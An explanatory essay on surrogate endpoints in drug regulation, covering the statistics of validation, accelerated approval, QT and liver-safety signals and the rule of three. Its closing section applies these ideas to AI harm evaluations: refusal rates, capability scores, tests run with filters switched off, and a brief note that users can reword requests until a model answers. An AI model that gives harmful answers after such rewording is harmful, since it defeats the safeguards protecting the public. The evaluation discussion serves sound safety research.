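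The proportion explained can also fall below 0% or above 100%. In the invented rhythm trial, the drug adds 5 percentage points to the death rate, and after adjusting for rhythm it adds 8.2, so the surrogate "explains" −64% of the effect. If adjustment reverses the direction of the effect, the figure exceeds 100%. Another problem is that a good surrogate responds strongly to treatment, so nearly everyone on the drug has a good value and nearly everyone on placebo has a poor one. The regression then has few comparable patients for separating the drug's effect from the surrogate's.

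Newer versions define this proportion more carefully. Le Coent, Legrand and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of a Longitudinal Marker as a Surrogate Using Mediation Analysis*, split the drug's effect on survival into two parts. The indirect part is the difference between survival on the drug and survival on the drug if the marker had behaved as it does on placebo. The proportion is the indirect part divided by the total effect. They report that researchers typically want it to be above 0.8, though there is no formal agreement on that figure. The method assumes that the model accounts for everything that influences both the marker and survival, but a model can leave out factors like the frailty of the 400 patients in the invented trial.

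### Comparing many trials

Buyse and Molenberghs concluded in 1998 that the proportion explained mixes up two separate quantities. One is how closely the surrogate and the endpoint are associated in individual patients, after adjusting for treatment. The other is the size of the treatment's effect on the endpoint relative to its effect on the surrogate. In the eye trial, the treatment's effect was 0.66 on the endpoint and 0.70 on the surrogate, a ratio of about 0.94.

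It would be convenient if that ratio held for the next drug. An investigator could then measure the new drug's effect on vision at six months, multiply by 0.94, and have the effect at one year. But one trial supplies one pair of effects, which is a single point on a graph, and any number of lines pass through a single point. In 2000 Buyse, Molenberghs and three colleagues therefore moved to a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of many trials. In its simpler two-stage form it works like this:

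1. In each trial i, estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the clinical endpoint, βᵢ.
2. Plot each trial as a point, with αᵢ on the horizontal axis and βᵢ on the vertical.
3. Fit a line through the points: βᵢ = a + b·αᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is how far trial i lies from the line.

The trial-level R squared is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line accounts for, or 1 − Var(eᵢ)/Var(βᵢ). At 1, every trial lies on the line, and the effect on the surrogate determines the effect on the endpoint. At 0, knowing the effect on the surrogate doesn't help predict the effect on the endpoint. The individual-level R squared measures how closely a patient's surrogate value tracks that patient's outcome after adjusting for treatment and trial.

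The line's intercept and slope matter as well as the scatter around it. Weir and Taylor describe a Bayesian version by Daniels and Hughes in which the line for a good surrogate has an intercept a of zero and a nonzero slope b. The zero intercept means that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has, on average, no effect on the endpoint, much as Prentice's definition requires.

The two associations can differ a great deal. Waser, Quintana and colleagues (2024), in *Pathological response in resectable non–small cell lung cancer*, studied patients who received drugs, sometimes with radiotherapy, to shrink a lung tumour before surgery. Across 20 studies and 6,530 patients, those whose surgical specimen contained no living cancer cells had about half the risk of death of the others (hazard ratio 0.49, interval 0.42 to 0.57). Yet across the randomised trials, the paper found no correlation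 between a treatment's effect on these complete responses and its effect on survival. There were few randomised trials and the search ended in March 2019, so the analysis could have missed a real relationship. Still, anyone who relied on the halved risk would have been far too confident in the surrogate.

Patients whose tumours vanish may simply have had more treatable cancers. Such differences are much less likely to distort the trial-level association, because each point on the graph compares randomised groups.

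The same gap appears in chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a slow blood cancer. *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* (Simon, Al-Sawaf and colleagues, 2024) summarises an analysis of 12 trials with 4,237 patients. The surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Progression-free survival at two years and overall survival at five years had a correlation of 0.97. The treatments' effects on the two endpoints had a correlation of 0.75, for an R squared of 0.56.

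Cancer surrogates generally do poorly on this measure. A systematic review that Manyara and colleagues cite found that 52% of the surrogates used in cancer trials had a trial-level correlation with overall survival of 0.7 or less, and only 23% reached 0.85.

### The surrogate threshold effect

An R squared of 0.56 is little help in deciding what to conclude when a new drug improves progression-free survival by a third. In 2006 Burzykowski and Buyse proposed a more practical number, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which a real effect on the endpoint can be predicted. To find it, they draw a prediction band around the fitted line, wide enough to contain the effect on the endpoint in a new trial 95% of the time. When the effect on the surrogate is close to zero, the band includes "no effect on the endpoint", so a small improvement in the surrogate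 does not reliably predict a benefit. If the slope is steep enough and the scatter small enough, the threshold is the point beyond which the whole band shows a benefit.

A noisy relationship between the surrogate and the outcome raises the threshold, sometimes beyond any effect a drug could achieve. This is how Lassere and colleagues could find a blood pressure threshold for strokes but none for deaths.

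Simon and colleagues give an example from follicular lymphoma, another slow blood cancer. The surrogate was the share of patients in complete remission 30 months after starting treatment. Across 13 trials with 3,837 patients, its trial-level R squared with progression-free survival was 0.88. If half the control patients are in remission at 30 months, a new treatment has to raise that share by at least 11 percentage points for the surrogate to predict a significant benefit. A trial that finds a gain of 15 points with an interval from 8 to 22 doesn't support that prediction, because the true gain could be below 11. An interval from 12 to 18 would support it, because the whole interval is above the threshold.

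Progression-free survival, the benefit that remission at 30 months predicts, is itself only a surrogate. Nobody has examined whether remission at 30 months predicts overall survival in follicular lymphoma. In a separate analysis of 22 trials in this disease, the R squared between treatment effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival was 0.15. If that relationship is so weak, a treatment's effect on remission is little evidence that it extends life, even though remission strongly predicts progression-free survival.

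### How much evidence is enough

Agencies that decide which drugs a health system will pay for need to sort surrogates by the quality of the evidence for them. Many use a three-level scheme, which the health economist Oriana Ciani and colleagues updated in 2017. Level 1 is the best evidence.

| Level | Evidence that the surrogate is valid | An example at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | It plausibly lies on the path by which the disease does its harm | Superoxide production as a stand-in for infections in chronic granulomatous disease |
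| 2 | Patients with better values have better outcomes | Extra heartbeats as a stand-in for sudden death, before the arrhythmia trial |
| 1 | Across randomised trials, effects on the surrogate go with effects on the clinical endpoint | Blood pressure as a stand-in for stroke |

Superoxide and extra heartbeats both proved to be poor surrogates. Level 1 normally requires a meta-analysis of randomised trials. Weir and Taylor add that the trials should match the new treatment in disease, treatment class, comparator and the stage at which patients receive it.

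The scheme doesn't say how strong a level 1 association must be. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which advises on the benefits of new drugs, is unusual in giving numbers. Its rules appear in *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) and apply to the correlation R between the effects on the surrogate and the effects on the endpoint:

- R of 0.85 or more (R squared of 0.72) shows that the surrogate is valid.
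- R of 0.7 or less (R squared of 0.49) shows that it is not.
- Anything between leaves the matter unclear.

The institute applies these cut-offs only when the validation study is highly reliable, and it compares them with the 95% interval around R. According to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues, 2026), a surrogate counts as valid if the lower end of the interval is at least 0.85 and invalid if the upper end is at most 0.70. The correlation for tumour shrinkage on checkpoint inhibitors is 0.57, well below 0.70, but the surrogate's validity is unclear because the interval runs from 0.23 to 0.89.

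A lower confidence limit of 0.85 is very hard to reach. By the standard formula for the confidence interval of a correlation, an estimate of 0.95 needs about 15 trials for its lower limit to be that high, and an estimate of 0.90 needs about 85. Few diseases have 85 trials of comparable treatments that all recorded survival. The rule protects patients from weak surrogates, but it will also leave many sound ones unproven.

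For unclear cases, IQWiG uses the surrogate threshold effect. If the whole 95% confidence interval for the new drug's effect on the surrogate lies above the threshold, IQWiG can accept this as proof of an effect on the endpoint. If only the 80% interval lies above it, the evidence counts as an "indication". IQWiG lowers the grade if the validation studies are less reliable.

IQWiG applied its approach to 15 publications about colon cancer and six about breast cancer, and none consistently met recognised quality standards. Many pooled different treatments or stages of disease without establishing whether the results applied across them. Two studies of early colon cancer found a high correlation between disease-free and overall survival, but the institute rated the reliability of both as low and did not consider disease-free survival a proven surrogate.

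The cut-offs are conventions. IQWiG acknowledges that there is no generally accepted threshold, and Simon and colleagues note that some statisticians would accept a correlation above 0.5 while others want more than 0.8. There is no statistical reason to accept a surrogate at 0.85 and reject it at 0.84. How much error is tolerable depends on how sick the patients are, what other treatments they have, and how much a wrong prediction would harm them.

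### A surrogate that passed

Some surrogates meet this standard. Chronic kidney disease can take 10 to 20 years to reach kidney failure, when a patient needs dialysis or a transplant. Trials of early treatment can't run that long, so researchers measure the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, and how fast it declines (its slope). Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, set out the evidence for this slope at all three levels. It is biologically plausible as a surrogate because nobody reaches kidney failure without a fall in filtration. Patients whose rate falls faster also reach kidney failure more often.

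A research consortium pooled individual patient records from 66 randomised trials. At the trial level, the treatments' effects on the three-year slope predicted their effects on the clinical endpoint with an R squared of 0.97 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.00), so even the lower end of the interval is above IQWiG's threshold of 0.72. Slowing the decline by an extra 0.75 units a year was associated with a hazard of the clinical endpoint about 23% lower (interval 20% to 27%). The intercept was −0.04 (interval −0.09 to 0.01), so treatments that did not change the slope had little or no effect on the endpoint.

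Many treatments cause an immediate rise or fall in filtration that differs from their long-term effect, so a slope measured from the beginning can differ from one measured after the first months. The figures above are for the total change over three years.

The clinical endpoint in these trials usually combined dialysis or transplant with two laboratory measures of kidney function: a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that builds up as filtration falls, or a filtration rate below 15. Some of the near-perfect agreement must therefore come from measuring the same decline earlier and later, which is less impressive than predicting dialysis alone. But a filtration rate below 15 is close to kidney failure, and the step from there to dialysis is short compared with the step from suppressing abnormal heartbeats to survival.

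The FDA and the European Medicines Agency both accept the slope as a main endpoint, but neither currently accepts early change in urine protein levels as a valid surrogate. Taylor and colleagues explain that the validity of the protein measure would depend on the particular kidney disease and on whether the treatment acts on protein leakage at all.

### Why a surrogate is valid only for some treatments

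Buyse and Molenberghs point out that Prentice's definition of a valid surrogate involves the treatment as well as the surrogate and the endpoint. Showing that a surrogate meets the definition for one drug therefore doesn't show that it does so for another, unless the surrogate determines the endpoint exactly.

Pooling many trials loosens that restriction but doesn't remove it. The fitted line describes the treatments in those trials. Using it for a new drug assumes that the drug could have been one of them, with side effects of about the same kind and size. A drug with an unusual side effect breaks that assumption, and its surrogate data won't reveal this. If every trial on the graph tested a statin, the scatter around the line reflects differences among statins, not torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure.

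A surrogate's validity also depends on the disease, because the other threats to a patient affect how much of the patient's risk acts through the surrogate. Those threats change with age, the stage of illness and later treatments. Simon and colleagues note that longer progression-free survival is an unreliable guide to overall survival partly because better drugs are now available to patients who relapse. A surrogate can therefore become less useful as other treatments improve, even if the drug under test stays the same.

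How well a surrogate predicts outcomes can depend on the treatment and the disease. LDL cholesterol predicts the effect of statins on cardiovascular deaths, but Taylor and colleagues report that it seems to be less predictive for fibrates, an older class of cholesterol drug. In follicular lymphoma, traces of cancer left after treatment were a strong predictor of early relapse overall but not among patients who had received the antibody obinutuzumab. A review cited by Manyara and colleagues found that the trial-level validity of progression-free survival varied with the treatment, the site of the cancer and its stage.

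Restricting a validation study to one class of drug and one stage of disease makes its result more relevant but leaves fewer trials to estimate it from, so IQWiG's rule about the lower confidence limit becomes harder to meet. Pooling all the trials gives a narrower interval around an average that may fit no particular drug. IQWiG asks studies that pool different treatments to at least report how much the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome varies among them, but that variation is hard to measure with ten or so trials.

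Even blood pressure may not be a valid surrogate for every kind of treatment. Renal denervation lowers blood pressure by destroying nerves around the arteries of the kidneys. Manyara and colleagues discuss a trial of this procedure that used blood pressure as its main endpoint, based on evidence from drug trials. They say that the benefit of a given fall in pressure already differed between classes of drug, and that more evidence is needed to show that a fall produced by the procedure prevents strokes and deaths in the same way.

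## How do regulators use surrogates that have not been validated?

The kidney filtration slope had support from 66 randomised trials. Most surrogates have support from far fewer, but regulators still have to decide whether sick people can have a new drug, so they rely on many surrogates that nobody has validated. An agency may approve a drug because a surrogate suggests that it works, and ask the company to prove the benefit later. It may also restrict a drug, before anyone has been hurt, because a surrogate suggests that it is dangerous.

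### Tumour response, progression and survival

Most unvalidated surrogates for benefit are in cancer. Overall survival, the time from the start of treatment until death from any cause, is the clinical endpoint cancer specialists trust most, but it can take years to measure. Radiologists can measure a tumour on a scan every few weeks. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours disappear or shrink by a set amount. Under the most widely used criteria, that amount is a fall of at least 30% in the combined diameter of the measured tumours. For progression-free survival, a cancer usually counts as having progressed once that combined diameter has grown by 20% or a new tumour appears.

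According to Precision Medicine Online, tumours typically don't shrink by themselves, so shrinkage is a sign that a treatment is working. This lets a company measure response in a small trial with no control group. But a tumour can shrink and then become resistant to the drug. Progression-free survival measures how long a treatment controls the cancer, but it needs a comparison group because untreated cancers grow at very different speeds.

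Controlling a tumour for longer doesn't always lengthen life. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* (Gonzalez, Swersky and Salem, 2026) describes a trial that compared two liver cancer treatments delivered through the artery that feeds the tumour. The median time to progression was 26 months with radioactive beads and 6.8 months with chemotherapy, but survival did not improve. The trial was small and took place at a single hospital, so it could have missed a moderate gain in survival, but even a nearly fourfold difference in time to progression was a poor guide to how long patients would live.

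### Accelerated approval

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic. The agency's Robert Temple had already distinguished "validated" surrogates, good enough for full approval, from those "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, according to *Proxy Praxis* (2025), a defence of surrogates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Under the legal standard, as described on *Project Confirm*, the FDA's page on accelerated cancer approvals, a drug for a serious disease without good treatments can qualify for accelerated approval if it affects a surrogate "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit".

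In return, the company has to run a confirmatory trial. The regulation, which the FDA quotes in draft guidance, requires further study of the drug "to verify and describe its clinical benefit". If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval. A trial that starts after the drug goes on sale often struggles to recruit, since patients can get the drug without risking assignment to the control group. The FDA can now require the trial to be underway before approval. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reports that "underway" includes having started to enrol patients.

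The law sets no numerical threshold for "reasonably likely". The FDA publishes a table of more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* points out that the table doesn't rate the evidence for any of them. The same paper cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA ran on cancer surrogates. Only one of the studies found a strong correlation with overall survival.

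Regulators can interpret the standard very loosely. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, although several large trials had shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. Three of the agency's advisers resigned in protest, and the manufacturer later withdrew the drug.

### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

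Bevacizumab (brand name Avastin) blocks the growth of the blood vessels that feed a tumour. In a trial of 722 patients with advanced breast cancer, half received bevacizumab with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel and half received paclitaxel alone. The median time to progression or death was 11.8 months with bevacizumab and 5.9 months without it. Median survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 months without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. In February 2008 the FDA granted accelerated approval, although its expert committee had voted 5 to 4 against it.

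Two further trials combined bevacizumab with other chemotherapy drugs. Progression-free survival improved by only about one to three months, and patients did not live longer. Some suffered severe high blood pressure, bleeding or heart failure. In November 2011 the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked the breast cancer approval. The European Medicines Agency had looked at much the same evidence but kept its approval of bevacizumab with paclitaxel.

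Progression-free survival did not predict overall survival, and the effect on progression-free survival was much smaller in the later trials. Accelerated approval is exposed to both problems because it often relies on a single early trial.

In advanced colorectal cancer, by contrast, bevacizumab lengthened both median progression-free survival, from 6.2 to 10.6 months, and median overall survival, from 15.6 to 20.3 months, among 813 patients. The Institute for Progress describes progression-free survival as highly predictive of overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer but as having little validity in breast cancer. One likely reason, as in the slow blood cancers, is that breast cancer patients often live for years after progression, and the treatments they receive in that time can affect how long they survive.

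### How many approvals held up

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed cancer approvals for more than five years and looked for gains in survival or quality of life. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and looked only for gains in survival. Both counted each use of a drug for a particular disease (an indication) separately, so one drug can appear several times.

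| | Liu and colleagues | Naci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of accelerated approval | 2013–2017 | 2012–2020 |
| Indications | 46 | 90 |
| Converted to regular approval | 29 (63%) | 51 (57%) |
| Withdrawn | 10 (22%) | 16 (18%) |
| Still under accelerated approval | 7 (15%) | 23 (26%) |
| Trials showed a benefit to patients | 20 (43%) | 27 (30%) |
| Trials did not show one | 19 (41%) | 30 (33%) |
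| Not yet known | 7 (15%) | 33 (37%) |

The FDA often accepts another surrogate as confirmation, so some drugs have won regular approval without showing a benefit to patients. Liu and colleagues examined 48 conversions from accelerated to regular approval between 2013 and 2023. Nineteen relied on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival and seven on tumour response. The FDA granted the remaining one despite a negative trial. Cliff argues in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) that after conversion the agency has much less leverage to get trials finished or drugs withdrawn.

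The FDA has become quicker to act on failures. Over the period Liu and colleagues studied, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. An earlier FDA review, summarised by RAPS, covered 93 cancer indications from 1992 to May 2017. The agency had withdrawn only 5% of them, but companies had not finished the required follow-up work for 40%, so the low withdrawal rate was weak evidence that the surrogates had predicted clinical benefit.

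A trial can miss a real survival gain if it is too small, or if control patients switch to the drug once their cancer progresses. Trials can also exaggerate a gain. Van de Weerdt and colleagues looked at trials that gave the prostate cancer drug abiraterone earlier than usual. Between 42% and 78% of the control patients who had further treatment never received abiraterone, although it was already known to prolong life at that later stage, so those trials probably exaggerated the gain from starting early.

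### The evidence behind British appraisals

In England and Wales, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether an approved drug is worth its cost to the public health service. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (Wheaton and Bujkiewicz, 2025) reviewed NICE's published cancer appraisals from February 2022 to May 2023. Of the 47 with documents available, 18 used a total of 37 surrogates. The usual reason was that too few patients had died for the survival results to be meaningful.

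For 11 of the 37 surrogates (30%), the appraisal documents cited randomised trials in support. For seven (19%) they cited observational studies, for 12 (32%) only clinical opinion, and for the other seven (19%) no evidence. Only two of the 37 had a calculation of how much benefit to expect from the effect on the surrogate. In one of these, for pembrolizumab after melanoma surgery, the surrogate threshold effect was a hazard ratio of 0.77 for recurrence or death. The drug had achieved 0.57, well beyond that threshold.

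The other calculation concerned trastuzumab deruxtecan, a breast cancer drug. Its manufacturer argued that each extra five months of progression-free survival should extend life by about 8.7 months. That ratio is bold for a cancer in which progression-free survival has a poor record of predicting overall survival, though the relationship may be stronger in the HER2-positive subtype the drug treats.

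Weak evidence for the surrogates did not obviously reduce the drugs' chances of being recommended. NICE recommended 15 of the 18 for routine use (83%), compared with 82% of all the cancer drugs in the review. But the surrogates often mattered less than they appeared to in the submissions. Most of the economic models extrapolated from the few deaths so far, or borrowed survival data from elsewhere, instead of predicting survival from the surrogate. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz searched only for documents containing "surrogate" or "surrogacy", so they may have missed appraisals that used a surrogate without calling it one.

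### The case for approving early

When a drug works, waiting for survival data also means that some patients die sooner. Naci and colleagues estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs early through accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. By the end of 2022 they had gained about 76,000 years of life, or roughly five months each.

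Gains varied widely around that average. Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, produced 68% of the total gain, while 41 of the 90 indications produced none and four appeared to shorten life. Nearly half the patients took a drug for a use in which it did not prolong survival. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The cost per year gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. These model estimates assume no gain wherever survival data were missing, so the true benefit could be larger.

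*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is more positive. It compared patients in ordinary care and found better outcomes on most of the accelerated approval drugs it studied than on existing treatments. Most of the researchers work for the drug company Genentech, and because the study wasn't randomised, they can't rule out that healthier patients got the newer drugs.

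Surrogates also affect which drugs companies try to develop, because shorter trials leave more of a patent's life for sales. A 2015 study cited by the Institute for Progress found that the FDA relied on short-term surrogates for 92% of blood cancer approvals and 53% of solid tumour approvals, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. How much time surrogates save is less clear, and van de Weerdt and colleagues cite an analysis that found the gain relatively limited.

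A surrogate that fails for one drug can also prove reliable for a class of drugs, given enough trials. Bone density was a misleading surrogate for sodium fluoride. In December 2025, after a project that began in 2013, the FDA qualified bone density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials. The researchers did not need new trials, because decades of existing ones had recorded both bone density and fractures.

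The FDA's demands have varied. In 2008 it accepted a gain of 5.9 months in progression-free survival for bevacizumab. IBTimes UK's *FDA Rejects Promising Lung Cancer Drug Despite 48% Reduction in Risk* (2026) reports that in November 2026 it refused ivonescimab, which had cut the risk of progression or death by 48% and lengthened median progression-free survival from 4.4 to 6.8 months. The agency wanted a statistically significant gain in overall survival. Two months earlier, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo had withdrawn their application for another lung cancer drug, ifinatamab deruxtecan, after the FDA judged the data insufficient for accelerated approval. The drug's response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrank, was 48.2%. According to BioSpace's *Merck, Daiichi Sankyo retract accelerated approval request for lung cancer ADC*, the agency had also temporarily paused the drug's larger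 trial because more patients than expected were dying of lung inflammation. A response rate does not measure such deaths.

### A warning on the electrocardiogram

AI evaluators use something closer to a surrogate for harm. They mostly look for signs of danger before release, and some developers tighten their safeguards when a test score reaches a set level, without proof that anyone would be harmed. Drug regulators have done something similar with heart rhythms for two decades.

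The QT interval, measured on an electrocardiogram, is the time from when the heart's lower chambers start to activate electrically until they have recovered. It lasts about 400 milliseconds at rest and shortens as the heart speeds up, so cardiologists correct it for heart rate (QTc). Many drugs lengthen the interval by blocking a potassium channel that heart cells need for recovery. A long recovery can set off torsades de pointes, a fast, twisting rhythm that may stop by itself or turn into fatal fibrillation.

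Terfenadine, a popular allergy drug, lengthened QTc (the QT interval corrected for heart rate) by only about 6 milliseconds on average at the normal dose. The effect was far larger in people who also took drugs that stopped the body from breaking it down, such as the antifungal ketoconazole. Some of them died, and terfenadine left the US market in 1998. Torsades, the dangerous heart rhythm linked to a long QT interval, is too rare to show up in an ordinary trial, but researchers can measure a drug's effect on the QT interval in a few dozen volunteers.

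In 2005 drug regulators and companies from the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on a guideline, ICH E14, which introduced the thorough QT study. Healthy volunteers receive the drug at its normal dose and usually at a much higher one, to mimic patients whose bodies clear it slowly. The volunteers also receive a placebo and a positive control, usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which is known to lengthen the QT interval by roughly 10 milliseconds. If the investigators can't detect the control's effect, they can't trust a finding that the new drug has no effect.

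The study counts as negative only if, at every time point after the dose, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the drug's effect on QTc is below 10 milliseconds. The guideline sets the threshold of concern at an average effect of around 5 milliseconds, because drugs below that do not appear to cause torsades. Noisy data count against the drug, which reverses the burden of proof in a trial of benefit, where noisy data keep a company from claiming that its drug works.

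Suppose the estimated effect at each time point has a standard error of 2 milliseconds. The upper limit is 1.645 × 2, or 3.3, milliseconds above the estimate, so a drug passes only if every estimate is below 6.7. A drug that truly adds 10 milliseconds at even one time point has at most a 5% chance of passing. A drug that adds a harmless 3 milliseconds throughout has about a 3% chance of failing at any one time point. Over ten time points, its chance of failing at least once would be about 28% if the errors were independent. Errors at neighbouring times tend to be similar, so the real figure is lower, but the rule clearly allows a higher rate of false alarms than of misses.

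A drug can still be approved after a positive thorough QT study, but the company has to collect more electrocardiograms in later trials, and the label usually carries a warning for doctors. No drug that passed such a study appears to have left the market because of torsades. But the study assesses only the risk of torsades. Encainide and flecainide act mainly on sodium channels, and ICH E14 does not cover drugs for rhythm disorders.

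The false alarms have kept drugs from patients who might have benefited. Ranolazine, for chest pain, lengthens QTc by a few milliseconds. Largely for that reason, the FDA approved it in 2006 only for patients whom other drugs had failed to help. A trial of 6,560 people with acute heart disease then found long runs of rapid heartbeats in 5.3% of patients on ranolazine and 8.3% on placebo, with no excess of deaths on ranolazine. The drug also blocks a sodium current, which seems to offset the danger of a longer QTc. The FDA lifted the restriction in 2008.

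A thorough QT study can cost more than a million dollars. Long before human trials, many companies drop compounds that block the potassium channel, and nobody knows how many of these would have been safe. In 2013 scientists from the FDA and industry began work on a laboratory test covering several heart channels, partly because they thought the existing approach was stopping useful drugs from being developed. Since 2015 regulators have let companies replace the thorough QT study with careful measurements from their early trials.

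### Hy's law

Liver failure caused by drugs is also too rare for most trials. The liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman noticed that when a drug damaged liver cells badly enough to cause jaundice, at least one patient in ten died. FDA guidance from 2009 turned his observation into a rule. A patient is a Hy's law case if three things hold:

- ALT, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged liver cells, reaches at least three times the upper limit of normal.
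- Bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood, rises above twice its upper limit, with no sign of a blocked bile duct.
- Doctors find no other explanation, such as viral hepatitis.

The drug group as a whole should also have more ALT rises than the control group. The FDA considers one Hy's law case in a company's trials worrying, and it considers two highly predictive of severe liver injury once many people take the drug.

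ALT alone would be a poor surrogate. Tacrine, an early Alzheimer's drug, raised it above three times the upper limit of normal in about a quarter of patients, yet liver failure was extremely rare. If bilirubin also rises, doctors can tell that the liver is losing function as well as cells.

The diabetes drug troglitazone shows how the rule works. Of 2,510 people who took it in trials before approval, 48 had ALT above three times the upper limit of normal, and two of those became jaundiced. Both recovered, and nobody's liver failed. Two cases in 2,510 is about 1 in 1,250, so if one such patient in ten goes on to die or need a transplant, the expected rate is about 1 in 12,500. Some 1.9 million Americans took troglitazone between 1997 and 2000, which implies about 150 cases of liver failure. Doctors had reported about 90, and they usually report only a fraction of cases. The agreement was partly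 luck, since with only two jaundiced patients the prediction could reasonably have been anything from about 20 to 550, but the trials still gave a usable warning of liver failure.

Hy's law produces false alarms too. Several people in a hundred have Gilbert's syndrome, a harmless inherited condition that raises bilirubin, and a mild ALT rise can make them look like cases. Panels of liver specialists review each suspected case for this reason. The panels' mistakes are hard to count, because a company that abandons a drug after two cases never finds out whether it would have been safe. When a dangerous drug is approved, as troglitazone was, the deaths are visible, so a regulator who learns only from visible mistakes will tend to become more cautious than the evidence warrants.

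Neither QTc nor Hy's law has been shown to have the trial-level association required of a surrogate for benefit, because trials record too few cases of torsades or liver failure to measure it. Regulators have instead checked both measures against drugs already known to be dangerous or safe.

### The rule of three

Sometimes a trial records no cases of a harm at all. Suppose the true risk per patient is p and the trial has n patients, whose outcomes are independent. The chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that is still compatible with zero cases, at the usual 95% level, is the p for which that chance is 5%:

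(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Zero cases among 300 patients are compatible with a risk of up to 1%, and zero among 3,000 with a risk of up to 1 in 1,000.

The international guideline on safety data for drugs taken long-term for non-life-threatening conditions recommends treating about 1,500 patients in total, including 100 for at least a year. If none of the 1,500 suffers liver failure, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 500. For a harm that takes a year to develop, only the 100 count, so the risk could be as high as 3% even if none of them suffers it.

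None of the 2,510 patients in troglitazone's trials had liver failure, so by the rule of three the true risk could have been as high as about 1 in 840. Among 1.9 million users, that risk would have meant nearly 2,300 cases. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case at a true risk of 1 in 12,500, the company would have needed about 37,500 patients. This is why regulators look for jaundice, which is about ten times more common than liver failure.

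The limit of 3/n applies only to people like those in the trial, over the same length of time, and to harms that the investigators would have noticed. For example, terfenadine can cause dangerous heart rhythms in people who also take ketoconazole, and a trial that included no such people could not put a limit on that risk. The rule also does not help with harms that are common anyway, such as heart attacks, because they will occur in both groups and only a comparison can show whether the drug added any.

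The same arithmetic applies to a test of an AI model. If evaluators send 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses all of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 answers in every million requests. Even that limit holds only if real users write requests like the evaluators', but someone who wants an answer can keep rewording the question until the model gives one.

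## Which AI harm measures are surrogates, and for what?

A surrogate endpoint predicts the effect of a treatment, so we have to decide what the treatment is before we call a refusal rate or a benchmark score a surrogate. If the treatment is the release of a new model, its effect is the harm the release adds to a world that already has search engines, textbooks and older models. If the treatment is a safeguard, such as refusal training or a filter that blocks dangerous answers, its effect is the harm the safeguard prevents. The same score can be a fair surrogate for one of these effects and a poor one for the other.

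### Releasing a model and adding a safeguard

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of one OpenAI model that differ only in their safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave them the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory work with viruses. All the versions scored about 60%, excluding questions they refused. Excluding refusals is a sensible way to estimate what the model knows, and so what an attacker could learn after getting past the safeguards. But a model that refused nine questions in ten could still score 60% on the rest, so the score can't detect the effect of a safeguard.

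SecureBio also asked for help evading DNA manufacturers' checks on orders. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version refused 2.1% of these requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an update that refused all of them. The update made no difference to ordinary users on this test, because every version with the full set of filters had refused every request. It matters only if someone gets around the filters or has permission to work without them.

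A refusal rate is a more natural surrogate for the effect of a safeguard than for the effect of releasing a model. For example, a small model that answers every dangerous question with nonsense has a refusal rate of zero, but releasing it adds almost no harm.

Some test scores depend on both what a model knows and how often it refuses to answer. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, has the same weights (learned parameters) as the company's general model GPT-6 Astra, but refuses less. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports their results on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and got 78.3% right, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right. Because the models share the same weights, the 15-point gap is not a difference in knowledge.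 To estimate how much knowledge refusals might be hiding, OpenAI also computes a score that counts each refusal as a correct answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 scores 85.0% on this measure, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability.

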